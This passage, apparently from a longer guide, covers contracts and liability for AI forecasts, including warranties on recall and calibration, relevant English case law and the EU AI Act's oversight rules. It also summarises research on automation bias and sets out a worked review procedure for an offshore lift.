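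The contract's definition of a forecast has to match how people will use it. naviHealth told KFF Health News that its predictions "are estimates only", but that phrase has little effect on someone whose job depends on staying within 1% of the predictions. A customer who wants to use a forecast only as a guide should agree not to base staff targets or automatic cut-offs on it, and the supplier should have the right to check.

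The contractor might also forward the wave forecast to the barge owner, the client and an insurer, none of whom has any agreement with the supplier. The contract should name who may rely on the forecast and for which decisions. The supplier needs to know if the client will rely on it too, because a forecast good enough for choosing a day may not be good enough for deciding who pays for a wrecked module.

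### A model that is 95% accurate

Foley & Lardner's *AI Predictive Maintenance in the Manufacturing and Supply Chains*, a law firm's guide for manufacturers, describes a supplier that promises "95% accuracy" in a sales presentation. Six months later the system misses a worn bearing in a welding robot, which could happen even if the accuracy claim were true. The line stops, and the manufacturer's customer charges it for deliveries that arrive 36 hours late.

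Take an invented plant with 1,000 machine-weeks of records, meaning one machine observed for one week, 1,000 times over. Machines failed in 20 of them. The model raised 60 alerts:

| | Failure | No failure |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 15 | 45 |
| No alert | 5 | 935 |

*Accuracy* is the share of all cases the model classified correctly (here, (15 + 935) / 1,000, or 95%). *Precision* is the share of alerts that were real (15 of 60, or 25%). *Recall* is the share of failures the model flagged (15 of 20, or 75%). A model that never raised an alert would have a recall of zero and an accuracy of 98%.

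The less accurate model is much more valuable. If an inspection costs €1,000, a planned repair €10,000 and a breakdown €50,000, the 20 failures cost €1 million with no alerts. With the less accurate model, the plant pays €60,000 for inspections, €150,000 for planned repairs and €250,000 for the five breakdowns the model missed. The total is €460,000, so a buyer who chose the more accurate model would pay €540,000 more.

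### Warranties and how to game them

A *warranty* here is a contractual promise that the system will meet a stated standard. Recall suits maintenance because missed failures are expensive. Calibration matters when the customer uses the probabilities themselves, and interval coverage matters for quantities such as repair times and hospital stays. Useless forecasts can easily meet any one of these standards if the contract sets no other.

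| Warranty | How a supplier could cheat | Extra term |
|---|---|---|
| Recall of at least 70% | Raise an alert for every machine every week | No more than 80 alerts per 1,000 machine-weeks |
| Failures match the stated probabilities | Give every machine the average chance, 2% | A Brier score at least 10% lower than that forecast would earn |
| 90% of outcomes fall inside the 90% ranges | Make nine ranges absurdly wide and the tenth absurdly narrow | A limit on the average interval score |

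The Brier requirement is realistic for the invented plant. Forecasting 2% for every machine would score 0.0196, while forecasting 25% for machines with an alert and 0.5% for the rest would score 0.0162, about 17% lower. The contract should also specify the groups used to check calibration. Suppose a supplier forecasts 5% for half the machines and 45% for the other half, and a quarter of each half fail. If all forecasts from 0% to 50% are grouped together, they will look perfectly calibrated because the average forecast and the overall failure rate are both 25%.

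The *interval score* charges a forecast for the width of its range and, much more heavily, for missing the outcome:

score = (U − L) + (2/α) × distance by which the outcome missed the range,

where L and U are the ends of the range and α is the intended rate of misses. For a 90% range, α is 0.1, so each day outside costs as much as 20 days of width. A forecast of 10 to 24 days scores 14 if the patient stays 20 days and 54 if the patient stays 26. Lower is better, and neither very wide nor very narrow ranges do well on average. The parties could require the supplier to beat a simple benchmark, such as ranges drawn from last year's stays for the same diagnosis.

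The contract also needs to set a minimum notice period, say 48 hours, because otherwise an alert one minute before a bearing seizes would count towards recall. A supplier could also raise its scores by giving no forecast for difficult machines. The contract can remove that incentive by counting a missing forecast as "no alert" whenever the customer's data arrived.

The customer can distort the figures too. Logging every minor stoppage as a failure lowers the model's measured recall. Replacing a part after each alert hides whether it would have failed, much as ending payment on the projected day hides how long a patient needed care. An independent engineer could check a sample of replaced parts against an agreed standard of wear.

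Twenty failures are also a very small sample for judging a warranty. If the warranty promises to catch 70% of failures, a system with a true detection rate of 75% would catch fewer than 14 out of 20, and so breach the contract, about 21% of the time. A system with a true rate of only 60% would pass about 25% of the time. With 100 failures, those chances fall to about 10% and 2.5%, but a plant with 50 machines would need nearly two years to record that many. The parties could agree to investigate jointly after one bad quarter and to base any payment only on the longer record.

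### Data, mistakes and lost days

After a missed failure, suppliers often blame the customer's sensors. Foley & Lardner recommend setting data standards in advance, with a duty to notify the other side when data fall below them and a set time to fix the problem. The duty to notify matters most for a forecast. If a vibration sensor stops sending data on Monday and the system still shows a 1% chance of failure on Thursday, the supplier shouldn't be able to blame the sensor afterwards, because the supplier could have withdrawn the forecast.

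Standard software contracts often limit the supplier's liability to the subscription fees, which may be less than the cost of one breakdown. They also usually exclude indirect losses such as lost production, which make up most of the cost of a missed failure. Foley & Lardner advise manufacturers to negotiate both points.

If the supplier owed €50,000 for each missed failure and nothing for false alarms, its cheapest policy would be to raise an alert every time. The plant would then pay €1.2 million for 1,000 inspections and 20 planned repairs, more than it would lose with no system.

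A better arrangement charges for both mistakes in proportion to what they cost. A false alarm wastes a €1,000 inspection. A miss costs €39,000 more than an alert would have, since the plant pays €50,000 instead of €11,000. If the supplier pays a tenth of each amount, it does best by raising an alert whenever

3,900p > 100(1 − p),

or when the probability p is above 2.5%. That is also the plant's own threshold, since €1,000 is 2.5% of the €40,000 that a planned repair saves. On the record above the supplier would pay €24,000, which it could include in its price, and it would have no reason to raise too many alerts or too few.

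The contractor's agreement with the client for the offshore lift needs the same care. Suppose the client pays the €200,000 for a lost day only if the waves actually exceed 2.0 m, and insurance covers all but €400,000 of the average €5 million loss from lifting in high waves. With a 28% chance of high waves, waiting costs the contractor an average of €144,000, while lifting costs €112,000. The contractor therefore has a reason to lift, even though the combined expected loss to all parties from lifting is €1.4 million.

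Payment for waiting should therefore depend on the forecast at the time of the decision. For example, the client could pay whenever a forecaster chosen by both sides gives more than a 4% chance of high waves. The parties could instead use the alpha factor as the limit, though it has the weakness on uncertain mornings described earlier.

The contract also needs to specify who may override the forecast and what happens to the warranty if they do. A supplier should not have to pay for a breakdown if a planner dismissed a correct alert without looking at the machine. But if every override released the supplier from responsibility, planners would have a financial incentive to follow forecasts they had good reason to doubt. Some laws require human oversight regardless of the contract.

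### When a wrong forecast creates liability

A wrong forecast isn't automatically a legal breach. The leading English case is *Esso Petroleum v Mardon*, which the Court of Appeal decided in 1976. Esso had estimated that a new petrol station facing a main road should sell 200,000 gallons a year by its third year. The local authority then insisted on a layout that hid the pumps from passing drivers, but Esso still gave the original figure to Mardon, a prospective tenant. Mardon thought 100,000 to 150,000 gallons more likely but deferred to Esso's greater experience. The station sold 78,000 gallons in its first 15 months, and he lost his capital.

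The court held that Esso had in effect promised that it had prepared the forecast with reasonable care, because it had special knowledge and skill and had given the forecast to persuade Mardon to sign. It had not guaranteed sales of 200,000 gallons. Esso had not taken reasonable care, so it was liable for both breaking its promise and negligence. Mardon could recover what he had lost by taking the lease, but not the profits he would have made from selling 200,000 gallons.

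In *Bisset v Wilkinson* (1927), by contrast, a landowner in New Zealand told a buyer that the land could carry 2,000 sheep. Nobody had farmed sheep there before, and both men knew it. The Privy Council treated the statement as an honest opinion, and the buyer lost. A specialist AI company selling forecasts to a factory is much closer to Esso than to the landowner.

If the wave forecast supplier gives a 28% chance of waves exceeding the limit and they do exceed it, the outcome alone is no evidence of carelessness. The case for carelessness would be stronger if the supplier kept selling "90% ranges" that had contained only 71 of the last 100 outcomes and had never checked them, or if it failed to revise a forecast after conditions changed, as Esso did. Under a recall warranty, a supplier who misses the promised figure is in breach however careful it was. Customers who can't easily prove carelessness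 in someone else's model will usually prefer that kind of promise.

Statements about past performance carry a separate risk. "95% accurate" is a claim of fact, and in the invented plant it is true. But English courts can treat a literally true statement as a misrepresentation if it misleads by what it leaves out. A supplier who quotes the 95% figure to a buyer worried about breakdowns, without mentioning that a quarter of breakdowns go undetected, risks such a finding.

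### What disclaimers can and can't do

A disclaimer can make clear that a forecast is not a promise about the outcome and can limit who may rely on it. *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1964) established liability in English law for careless statements that cause financial loss, but the bank in that case was not liable for its faulty credit reference because it had given it "without responsibility".

English law has since set limits. Under the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977, a business can't exclude liability for death or injury caused by its negligence, such as in a crane accident. It can exclude liability for other losses caused by negligence only if the exclusion is reasonable. In *Smith v Eric S. Bush* (1989), a surveyor valued a modest house for a mortgage lender, knowing that the buyer would probably rely on the report. The House of Lords held that the disclaimer was unreasonable and the surveyor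 was liable to the buyer. Two companies of similar size, each with its own lawyers, have more freedom to divide the risk. Other countries have different rules.

A disclaimer can't easily undo a specific warranty, and it can't change a regulator's requirements. An American insurer that called its estimates "guidance" in every contract would still have to assess each Medicare patient individually.

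A disclaimer also does little to help the person reading the forecast, because "Forecasts are inherently uncertain" is equally true whether the chance of high waves that morning is 1% or 28%. A supplier who wants to warn the supervisor should show the 28% on the screen and keep the disclaimer for legal purposes.

### What each side wants

The supplier argues that its output is a probability, that the customer's data and decisions shape the result, and that a modest fee can't support unlimited liability. The customer replies that the supplier chose and trained the model and is the only one who can test it properly. Morgan Lewis' *AI Deliverables and Liability* (2026), a law firm's guide to work that suppliers produce with AI, sets out both positions and recommends placing each risk on the party that controls it. The supplier would be responsible for testing and for meeting the specification,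 and the customer for its own data, for using the output outside its agreed purpose, and for skipping a review it had promised.

Most of this applies to forecasts too. The supplier controls calibration and updates, so it should warrant its calibration record and announce new versions before they go live. The customer chooses the decision threshold and should bear the consequences if it is a bad one. For example, a customer who goes ahead with a lift at 28% because the median forecast was 1.6 m has no good reason to blame the forecast.

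Suppose a well-calibrated forecast gives a 3% chance of high waves, the contractor goes ahead under its 4% rule, and the waves exceed the limit anyway. Nobody has made a mistake, but somebody still has to pay for the module. Neither side controlled the outcome, so control can't be the basis for deciding who pays. The contract should settle that in advance, and the contractor will usually do better to insure against the loss than to argue afterwards that the forecast should have been 5%.

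## Giving a human reviewer the means to overrule the forecast

The supervisor on the barge can normally stop the lift, whatever the forecast. That power is of little use if the supervisor sees only a green light, has two minutes to sign the permit and expects trouble from head office over a lost day. Lawmakers now require human review of some AI outputs, but they have defined the reviewer's powers more clearly than the conditions needed to use them.

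### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, which include AI for credit scoring, education and public services, and AI in some regulated products. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the provider, the company that supplies the system, to enable the people overseeing it to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output in any particular situation, and stop the system safely. The provider must also enable them to remain aware of what the article calls automation bias, the tendency to trust such output too readily. The European Commission's *Article 26* separately requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

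None of these duties applies yet. Under an amending regulation of 8 July 2026, published on EUR-Lex, they apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. A system already on the market by then is exempt unless its design changes significantly, although providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Machinery will get its own version of the requirements. A wave forecast for a single lift probably isn't high-risk under the Act, but a forecast that helped a public authority decide who receives care could well be.

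Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, object that the article requires awareness of the bias but doesn't directly require anyone to reduce it. A provider could try to comply by adding a paragraph to the manual. An older experiment suggests this would help only partly. In *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and colleagues trained some participants in a simulated flight task to recognise automation bias. The training reduced errors of commission but not errors of omission, so people still missed events when the computer failed to alert them.

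Another objection is that the Act gives this duty to the wrong party, or to only one of the right ones. The provider designs the screen, but the deployer controls workload, staffing and training, which also affect over-reliance. Laux and Ruschemeier think courts could read a matching duty into the deployer's obligations, though the Act doesn't state one. They also see a risk that a provider worried about compliance could overcorrect and design a system that encourages people to doubt it, while the deployer and the people affected would bear the consequences of wrongly rejected outputs.

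Enforcement will be difficult because one decision rarely proves bias, especially when the forecast is probabilistic. If the contractor lifts on a 3% forecast and the waves then exceed the limit, the outcome doesn't show whether the supervisor thought about the forecast or just signed. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that experts could examine the time stamps on many decisions for signs of inattention. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes tests ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments on whether oversight works. Laux and Ruschemeier expect little support for requiring experiments on every high-risk system, and propose that technical standards at least refer to the current state of research.

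### When a probability counts as a decision

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sells banks a score that estimates how likely a person is to repay a loan. A bank refused a loan to a woman known in court papers as OQ after receiving a negative report from SCHUFA. When she asked how the agency had calculated her score, it explained the method only in broad terms, citing trade secrecy, and said its customers made the actual decisions.

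The EU's top court, the CJEU, rejected that division of responsibility in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it significantly affects them. The court held that calculating the score was itself such a decision when the bank "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to a refusal in almost all cases.

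The judges worried that counting only the bank's refusal as a decision would leave a gap in protection. The agency would not have to explain its score, and the bank could not explain it because it didn't know how the agency had calculated it. Automated decisions of this kind are unlawful unless they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. Even then, the person is entitled to safeguards, which normally include human intervention and a chance to contest the result.

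Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal blog, points out that the ruling depends on a factual finding about how banks used the score. A bank that often lent to people with poor scores, after checking their income and savings, would be in a different position. How often the outcome follows the score matters more than whose name is on the decision. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that an organisation could satisfy the AI Act's oversight rules and still be making automated decisions under Article 22. The ruling doesn't apply to the contractor's waves, because Article 22 covers only decisions about people, but a hospital or insurer that acts on a predicted length of stay should take it seriously.

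### The American guidance on clinical software

US law regulates some clinical software less if a clinician can check its recommendations. Since 2016, software that supports clinical decisions has not legally counted as a medical device if it meets four criteria. One is that a health professional can independently review the basis for its recommendations and so need not rely primarily on them.

In its nonbinding guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how it applies the criteria. It revised the guidance on 6 January 2026 and again on 29 January. According to Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a transcript of the later version, the FDA thinks urgency increases automation bias because users have too little time to consider other information. Software for critical, time-sensitive decisions therefore can't meet the review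 criterion.

Two of the FDA's examples are probability forecasts. The FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules for software that estimates a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events from ordinary clinical data, but it will regulate the same software as a device if the software predicts an event in the next 24 hours. The guidance also recommends telling the clinician about missing or corrupted inputs, describing the data behind the model in plain language, and putting the information most relevant to the decision first.

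The FDA's guidance of 6 January 2026 is more permissive than the 2022 version. *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), a comparison of the two versions by the law firm Cooley, notes that software can now give a single recommendation, or in some cases a risk score, without facing enforcement. Cooley also criticises the FDA for supporting its concern about automation bias with only one aeronautics article from 2004. The criticism of the footnote is fair, but newer medical evidence supports the concern.

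In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. Very experienced radiologists chose the right category 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% of the time when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%. All of them could see the image, so they had what they needed to review the suggestion. A weakness of the American criterion is that it tests whether a clinician can check a recommendation, which doesn't guarantee that anyone will.

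### Estimating before seeing the forecast

A reviewer who sees a forecast of 28% before making their own estimate will tend to look for reasons why 28% is about right. Writing down an estimate first gives the reviewer something to compare with the forecast and makes a large disagreement hard to overlook.

Much of the research on forcing people to reflect on AI advice goes back to *To Trust or to Think* (2021) by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, who borrowed "cognitive forcing" from medicine. In their experiment, 199 people chose ingredient swaps to reduce the carbohydrates in a meal. Some had to decide before seeing the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. These designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing the suggestion and an explanation, and the benefit was greater for people who enjoy demanding mental work. But people gave the lowest ratings to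 the designs that reduced over-reliance most, so a manager who chooses a review screen by staff preference could easily pick the least effective one.

Estimating first can also make people too attached to their own answer. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues found that veterinary radiologists who recorded a provisional finding before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion. Recording a provisional finding didn't noticeably lengthen the task.

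The visual-puzzle experiment by Cohen and colleagues is consistent with this. Participants answered first, and their accuracy reached only about 50% after they saw the AI's answer, although they could see on screen that the AI had been right about 76% of the time. Each extra point of confidence in their first answer, on a five-point scale, cut the odds of switching to a conflicting AI answer by about 42%. No participants saw the AI's answer first, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first made them reluctant to switch.

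Probabilities make disagreements easier to manage, because a reviewer doesn't have to choose one estimate and discard the other. If the supervisor's estimate is 10% and the corrected forecast is 28%, both are well above the contractor's 4% threshold and lead to the same decision. The disagreement matters only when the two estimates fall on opposite sides of the threshold. Few people can tell a 2% chance from a 5% chance unaided, so the supervisor could write "calm", "doubtful" or "rough" instead of a number and note the main reason.

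### Pauses and written reasons

A pause gives the reviewer time to check evidence besides the forecast, and a request for reasons makes it awkward to skip that check. *Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) found that people made fewer automation errors when they were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions.

A prompt that anyone can satisfy without thinking, such as a box marked "I have reviewed the forecast", is less promising. It has the same weakness as a sensor that checks for hands on a steering wheel, which a driver can satisfy without watching the road. Kahn and colleagues describe what happened after US regulators concluded that the design of Tesla's Autopilot didn't keep drivers engaged enough. In December 2023 Tesla recalled two million cars for a software update that added more prominent alerts and could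 suspend the feature for drivers who repeatedly ignored them. Drivers received no training, only a written summary they didn't have to read. Regulators opened a new investigation the following April, when the effect of the changes was still unclear.

Many organisations ask reviewers for reasons only when they depart from the system's recommendation. A busy reviewer who can agree with one click but must write a paragraph to disagree is more likely to agree. A better rule would require one specific fact for either decision, such as the latest buoy reading and its time for a marine forecast.

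Reviewers who are made to pause also need evidence to check the forecast against. Cohen and colleagues conclude from their 2026 experiments that different tasks need different support, since written explanations helped with the law-school questions but not with the visual puzzles. Making a supervisor wait 30 seconds before approving a forecast probably won't help if the supervisor has no buoy data or second forecast to compare it with.

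The delay is trivial for a heavy lift, but it takes up significant time for a ward manager who has 40 length-of-stay forecasts to approve before the morning meeting. A reviewer who meets the same pause 40 times will also soon learn to ignore it.

### A second reader

For remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, Article 14 requires at least two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for law enforcement and border control. Keeping the checks separate catches more errors. If each of two reviewers misses 30% of bad forecasts and their mistakes are independent, both will miss the same bad forecast only 9% of the time. If the second reviewer just trusts the first, the figure stays near 30%.

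In a flight simulation by Skitka, Mosier and colleagues, two-person crews missed events and followed wrong advice about as often as people working alone. Both crew members had the same computer in front of them, and each may also have relied on the other.

An independent reader should therefore make an estimate before seeing the forecast or the first reader's conclusion. The two readers can still make the same mistake if they use the same buoy or learned from the same instructor. A second reading roughly doubles the staff time, and somebody has to settle disagreements, so it makes sense for a €50 million module but not for every pump alert.

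### Sending doubtful cases to a specialist

An organisation can reserve its best people for the cases where they are most likely to help. *Enhancing the Reliability and Accuracy of AI-Enabled Diagnosis via Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinicians* (2023) by Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues describes a system that learns from past cases when to accept a diagnostic AI's output and when to pass the case to a clinician. On past breast-screening data from the UK, it produced 25% fewer false positives than the usual two readers without missing more cancers, and cut clinicians' workload by about two-thirds. These results were calculated from old cases, and clinicians who received only the difficult ones might work differently.

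It is easy to send a specialist the wrong forecasts, because an uncertain outcome can be mistaken for a doubtful forecast. A 50% chance of rain may be a sound forecast, and if it is, a specialist can't make the outcome more predictable. A specialist is more useful when the forecast itself is doubtful, for example because buoy readings contradict it, another model differs sharply, or the weather is unlike anything in the calibration record.

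Like waiting for a newer forecast, consulting a specialist is worthwhile only if it could change the decision. If the corrected forecast gives a 6% chance of high waves, and a marine forecaster is equally likely to revise it to 1% or 11%, the consultation is worth up to €75,000. If the corrected forecast gives 28%, and the forecaster could only revise it to 20% or 36%, the consultation is worth nothing because neither figure would change the decision.

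### Time, outside information and authority

A reviewer who has only the information the model had can do little except second-guess it. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied a child-welfare hotline in Pennsylvania where a technical fault produced some wrong risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. They had other information about the families, including what the caller had told them.

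For the lift, outside information could be a buoy reading, a call to a nearby vessel or a forecast from another supplier, but it has to be new. Weather centres feed observations into their models, so a reading taken before the forecast run began may already have influenced the 28%, and a supervisor who lowered the figure because of it would be counting it twice. A reading taken five hours after the run started is more useful.

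Reviewing fewer cases is often the only way to give each one enough time. A reviewer with an hour has 90 seconds for each of 40 patients, or ten minutes for each of the six most doubtful forecasts.

A reviewer's authority to overrule a forecast depends on incentives as much as on job title. Case managers with a target of staying within 1% of nH Predict's total had good reason not to challenge it. On the barge, the person who approves the lift shouldn't have a bonus that depends on finishing this week.

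Organisations can build in a preference for either the machine or the human. Kahn and colleagues contrast the US Army's Patriot missile system, where training and procedures favoured the automation, with the Navy's AEGIS system, where they favoured human judgement. Both approaches have gone wrong. Patriot batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft in Iraq in 2003. In 1988 the crew of an AEGIS ship, the USS Vincennes, shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. Crew members had reported that the airliner was descending towards the ship, but the system's data showed it climbing.

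### Recording overrides without penalty

An organisation can't learn whether its overrides help unless it records them and also records the cases where the reviewer agreed with the forecast. A useful entry contains the forecast and its time, the reviewer's first estimate, the decision, and the information that settled it.

If managers punish overrides that look unnecessary afterwards, people will avoid them or leave them out of the log. With a 4% threshold, nearly all overrides will look unnecessary. When a calibrated forecast gives a 5% chance of high waves, the right decision is to wait, but the sea will stay within the limit on 19 such mornings out of 20. A manager who asks "why did we lose that day?" after every calm morning will teach supervisors to lift at 5%, then at 10%.

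"Without penalty" should cover honest judgements, but not false entries or a refusal to look at the evidence. The argument for this protection is based more on reasoning about incentives than on experiments. Keeping a log also creates a legal risk. A court may order a company to hand it over after an accident, which gives lawyers a reason to recommend writing less down, although the same records could show that a supervisor acted with care.

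### Keeping skills through unaided work

A reviewer who always sees the forecast may slowly lose the ability to judge it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues reported an example in *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (2025), a study of four Polish centres that had introduced AI to point out growths during colonoscopies. In procedures done without the AI, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients before the AI was introduced and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so changes in patients or workload may explain part of the drop.

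The skills that fade with automation may be the ones a reviewer needs most. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator. Their hand-flying was mostly intact, but many struggled with the accompanying mental tasks, such as keeping track of the plane's position without a map display or recognising a failed instrument.

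One morning a week, the contractor could ask its planners to forecast the waves from charts and buoy data before they open the model's forecast, then compare both forecasts with the actual waves. No lift would depend on the exercise, so it would take little more than the planners' time. In a hospital, working without a good AI tool could harm patients, so staff could practise more safely on past cases. If the planners remain much worse than the model even with practice, they shouldn't be adjusting its forecasts.

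### When overrides make decisions worse

All these practices assume that human review is worth having. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, gives good reason to doubt this. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the people or the AI alone. Combining them tended to produce losses in decision tasks. It produced gains when the people alone outperformed the AI, and losses when the AI alone outperformed the people.

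That comparison is demanding because an organisation may not know in advance whether its staff or its model is better. Participants in experiments also rarely have anything like a supervisor's view of the sea. But the result shows that adding a person does not always help.

The 2026 experiments by Cohen and colleagues show how the gains and losses arise. In each case below, the AI was right on 60% of the questions, and the counts are calculated from how often people kept its right answers and corrected its wrong ones.

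| Task and support | Right AI answers lost, per 100 questions | Wrong AI answers corrected, per 100 questions | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual puzzles, AI answer and probabilities | 14.5 | 15 | 60.5% |
| Visual puzzles, AI answer and written explanation | 9.5 | 6.5 | 57% |
| Law-school questions, AI answer only | 22.5 | 11 | 48.5% |
| Law-school questions, AI answer and written explanation | 6.5 | 19 | 72.5% |

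When people saw probabilities on the visual puzzles, their overrides fixed almost exactly as many answers as they spoiled. The automatic rule for choosing between the AI's answer and the person's did better because it kept 95% of the AI's right answers, while people kept 76%, and it corrected only slightly fewer of the wrong ones (31% compared with 37.5%).

If an AI is right with probability a, and reviewers spoil a share h of its right answers and correct a share r of its wrong ones, review improves accuracy only when

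(1 − a)r > ah.

For overrides to improve accuracy, r has to be more than 1.5 times h if the AI is right 60% of the time, and more than 19 times h if it is right 95% of the time. The most successful group in the table corrected 47.5% of the wrong answers (r) and spoiled 10.8% of the right ones (h), a ratio of about 4.4. With the same habits and a 95% accurate AI, that group would have reduced accuracy from 95% to about 87%. People would probably override a better system less often, but they would have to become far more selective to avoid lowering its accuracy.

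Evidence from real workplaces is similarly discouraging, with some useful exceptions. In *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), Hoffman, Kahn and Li found that managers who more often overruled a job test hired people who left sooner. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, reports that about 90% of judges did worse than an algorithm when they overrode its bail recommendations. The other 10% did better, and seemed more likely to use relevant information that the algorithm lacked.

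*Effective Forecasting and Judgmental Adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) examined more than 60,000 company sales forecasts. Large adjustments tended to improve accuracy, while small ones often damaged it. Upward adjustments helped much less often than downward ones, which suggests optimism. People probably make large changes when they know something specific, such as an upcoming promotion, and small ones when they feel they ought to contribute.

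### Where to narrow or drop review

Case-by-case review is worth dropping when the model has a good record, the reviewers have no information it lacks, and their past overrides have made decisions worse. Review is also a poor safeguard when there is no time to think, and an automatic safe action is better then. Someone should still check the model's calibration and have the power to switch it off. Where the law requires a person to decide individual cases, as it does when American insurers deny care under Medicare, the organisation has to keep the review and improve it.

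Often the better answer is to allow overrides in only one direction. In the invented plant with 1,000 machine-weeks of records, a machine with an alert had a 25% chance of failing, and an inspection was worthwhile above 2.5%. To justify dismissing an alert, a planner would need evidence strong enough to bring 25% down to 2.5%. In odds, that is

(0.25 / 0.75) / (0.025 / 0.975) = 13,

so the evidence would have to be 13 times as likely for a sound machine as for a failing one. "It looked fine yesterday" is nowhere near that, although "we removed that pump on Tuesday" is. The planner should inspect after every alert unless a listed exception applies, and nobody needs to hold a meeting about it.

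A machine without an alert had about a 0.5% chance of failing. An odd noise heard by a mechanic justifies an extra inspection even if failing machines are only about five times as likely as healthy ones to make it. So the plant should make it easy for mechanics to add inspections and hard for planners to cancel them.

### A review procedure for the lift

The same asymmetry is stronger on the barge. At a 3% chance of high waves, the rule allows the lift. Evidence 1.35 times as likely before a rough morning as before a calm one would raise the chance to 4%, and stopping without that evidence would cost €50,000 more on average than lifting. At 28%, the rule requires the contractor to wait. Justifying a lift would take evidence more than nine times as likely before a calm morning as before a rough one, and lifting without it would cost €1.2 million more on average than waiting.

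A calm sea at dawn isn't enough. Suppose the sea is calm at dawn on 80% of mornings that stay within the limit and on 40% of those that later exceed it. Seeing it calm would reduce the 28% to about 16%, four times the threshold. The supervisor will find the view persuasive anyway, which is why the procedure should be in place beforehand:

1. Before opening the forecast, the supervisor checks the buoy and the weather chart and writes "calm", "doubtful" or "rough", with one reason.
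2. The supervisor opens the latest corrected forecast and compares it with both limits in the written rule, a 4% chance of waves above 2.0 m and a central forecast of 1.68 m.
3. If either limit fails, the lift waits. To reopen the question, somebody must produce evidence that the forecast didn't use. A marine forecaster who has seen neither the supervisor's note nor the supplier's percentage then gives a separate probability. The lift goes ahead only if a manager with no stake in the schedule agrees that the combined evidence puts the chance at or below 4%, and the central forecast is also within its limit.
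4. If both limits pass but the supervisor still has doubts, the supervisor can stop the lift without anyone's approval. So can the crane operator.
5. Just before the module leaves the barge, the supervisor spends ten minutes on the newest forecast and buoy reading. This is the last point at which stopping is easy.
6. The supervisor records the result in the log, whether or not the lift went ahead.

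On the contractor's morning, the lift stops at step 3 because the 28% probability fails the check, even though the central forecast of 1.6 m passes. On most mornings the steps will take the supervisor perhaps 15 minutes, and the marine forecaster will rarely get a call.

Even a good procedure can turn into a signature. The log will usually show it:

- Supervisors approve lifts within seconds of opening the forecast, or before the latest one has arrived.
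- The first estimate always matches the forecast, which suggests that people are looking at the screen before writing it.
- The same reason appears word for word on every form.
- Buoy readings are hours old, or missing.
- Managers reopen "wait" decisions regularly, but nobody ever stops a lift that the rule allows.

The absence of stops means little at first. A careful supervisor who would object on 5% of the mornings that pass the rule still has a 36% chance of raising no objections in 20 such mornings. After 60 the chance falls to about 5%, but a contractor with a few heavy lifts a year would wait many years to reach 60. The contractor could find out sooner by planting test cases with known faults. If the review does turn out to be a formality, another signature is unlikely to fix it. The contractor would do better to cut the number of forms and give the supervisor more time with the buoy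 data.

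## Measuring over-reliance and judging a decision afterwards

A supervisor who approves every lift may be trusting the forecast too much, or the forecasts may all have been sound. To tell which, the contractor has to know what the supervisor would have decided without the forecast, and whether the forecast was a good reason to change that decision.

### Why trust surveys and agreement rates mislead

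Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is an action. Someone might distrust a bank adviser but follow the advice because it is still the best on offer, or trust the adviser in general but reject one recommendation. Asking people how much they trust a system is the easiest approach, but their answers may not show how much they rely on it.

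Sun found that people's own ratings of their reliance on an AI explained only about 18% of the variation in how often they followed its advice. People who used the underlying evidence in their decisions tended to report relying on the AI less. A manager who treated a low reliance rating as a problem could correct the most careful reviewers.

Agreement rates don't measure over-reliance, because agreeing with a correct forecast isn't a mistake. If 90 of 100 forecasts are right, a reviewer who accepts those 90 and rejects the ten wrong ones agrees with the system 90% of the time. So does a reviewer who accepts all ten wrong forecasts and 80 of the right ones. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments. Eight reported agreement rates and eight reported how often people switched to the AI's answer, but neither measure takes into account whether the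 AI was right.

Counting right and wrong forecasts separately helps measure over-reliance, but someone who ends with a wrong answer may have started with it. Schemmer and colleagues therefore ask people to answer before they see the advice, so they can separate people the AI misled from people who were already wrong.

### Measures that use a first answer

With first answers on record, two rates describe the mistakes:

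over-reliance rate = right first answers abandoned for wrong advice / all right first answers that met wrong advice

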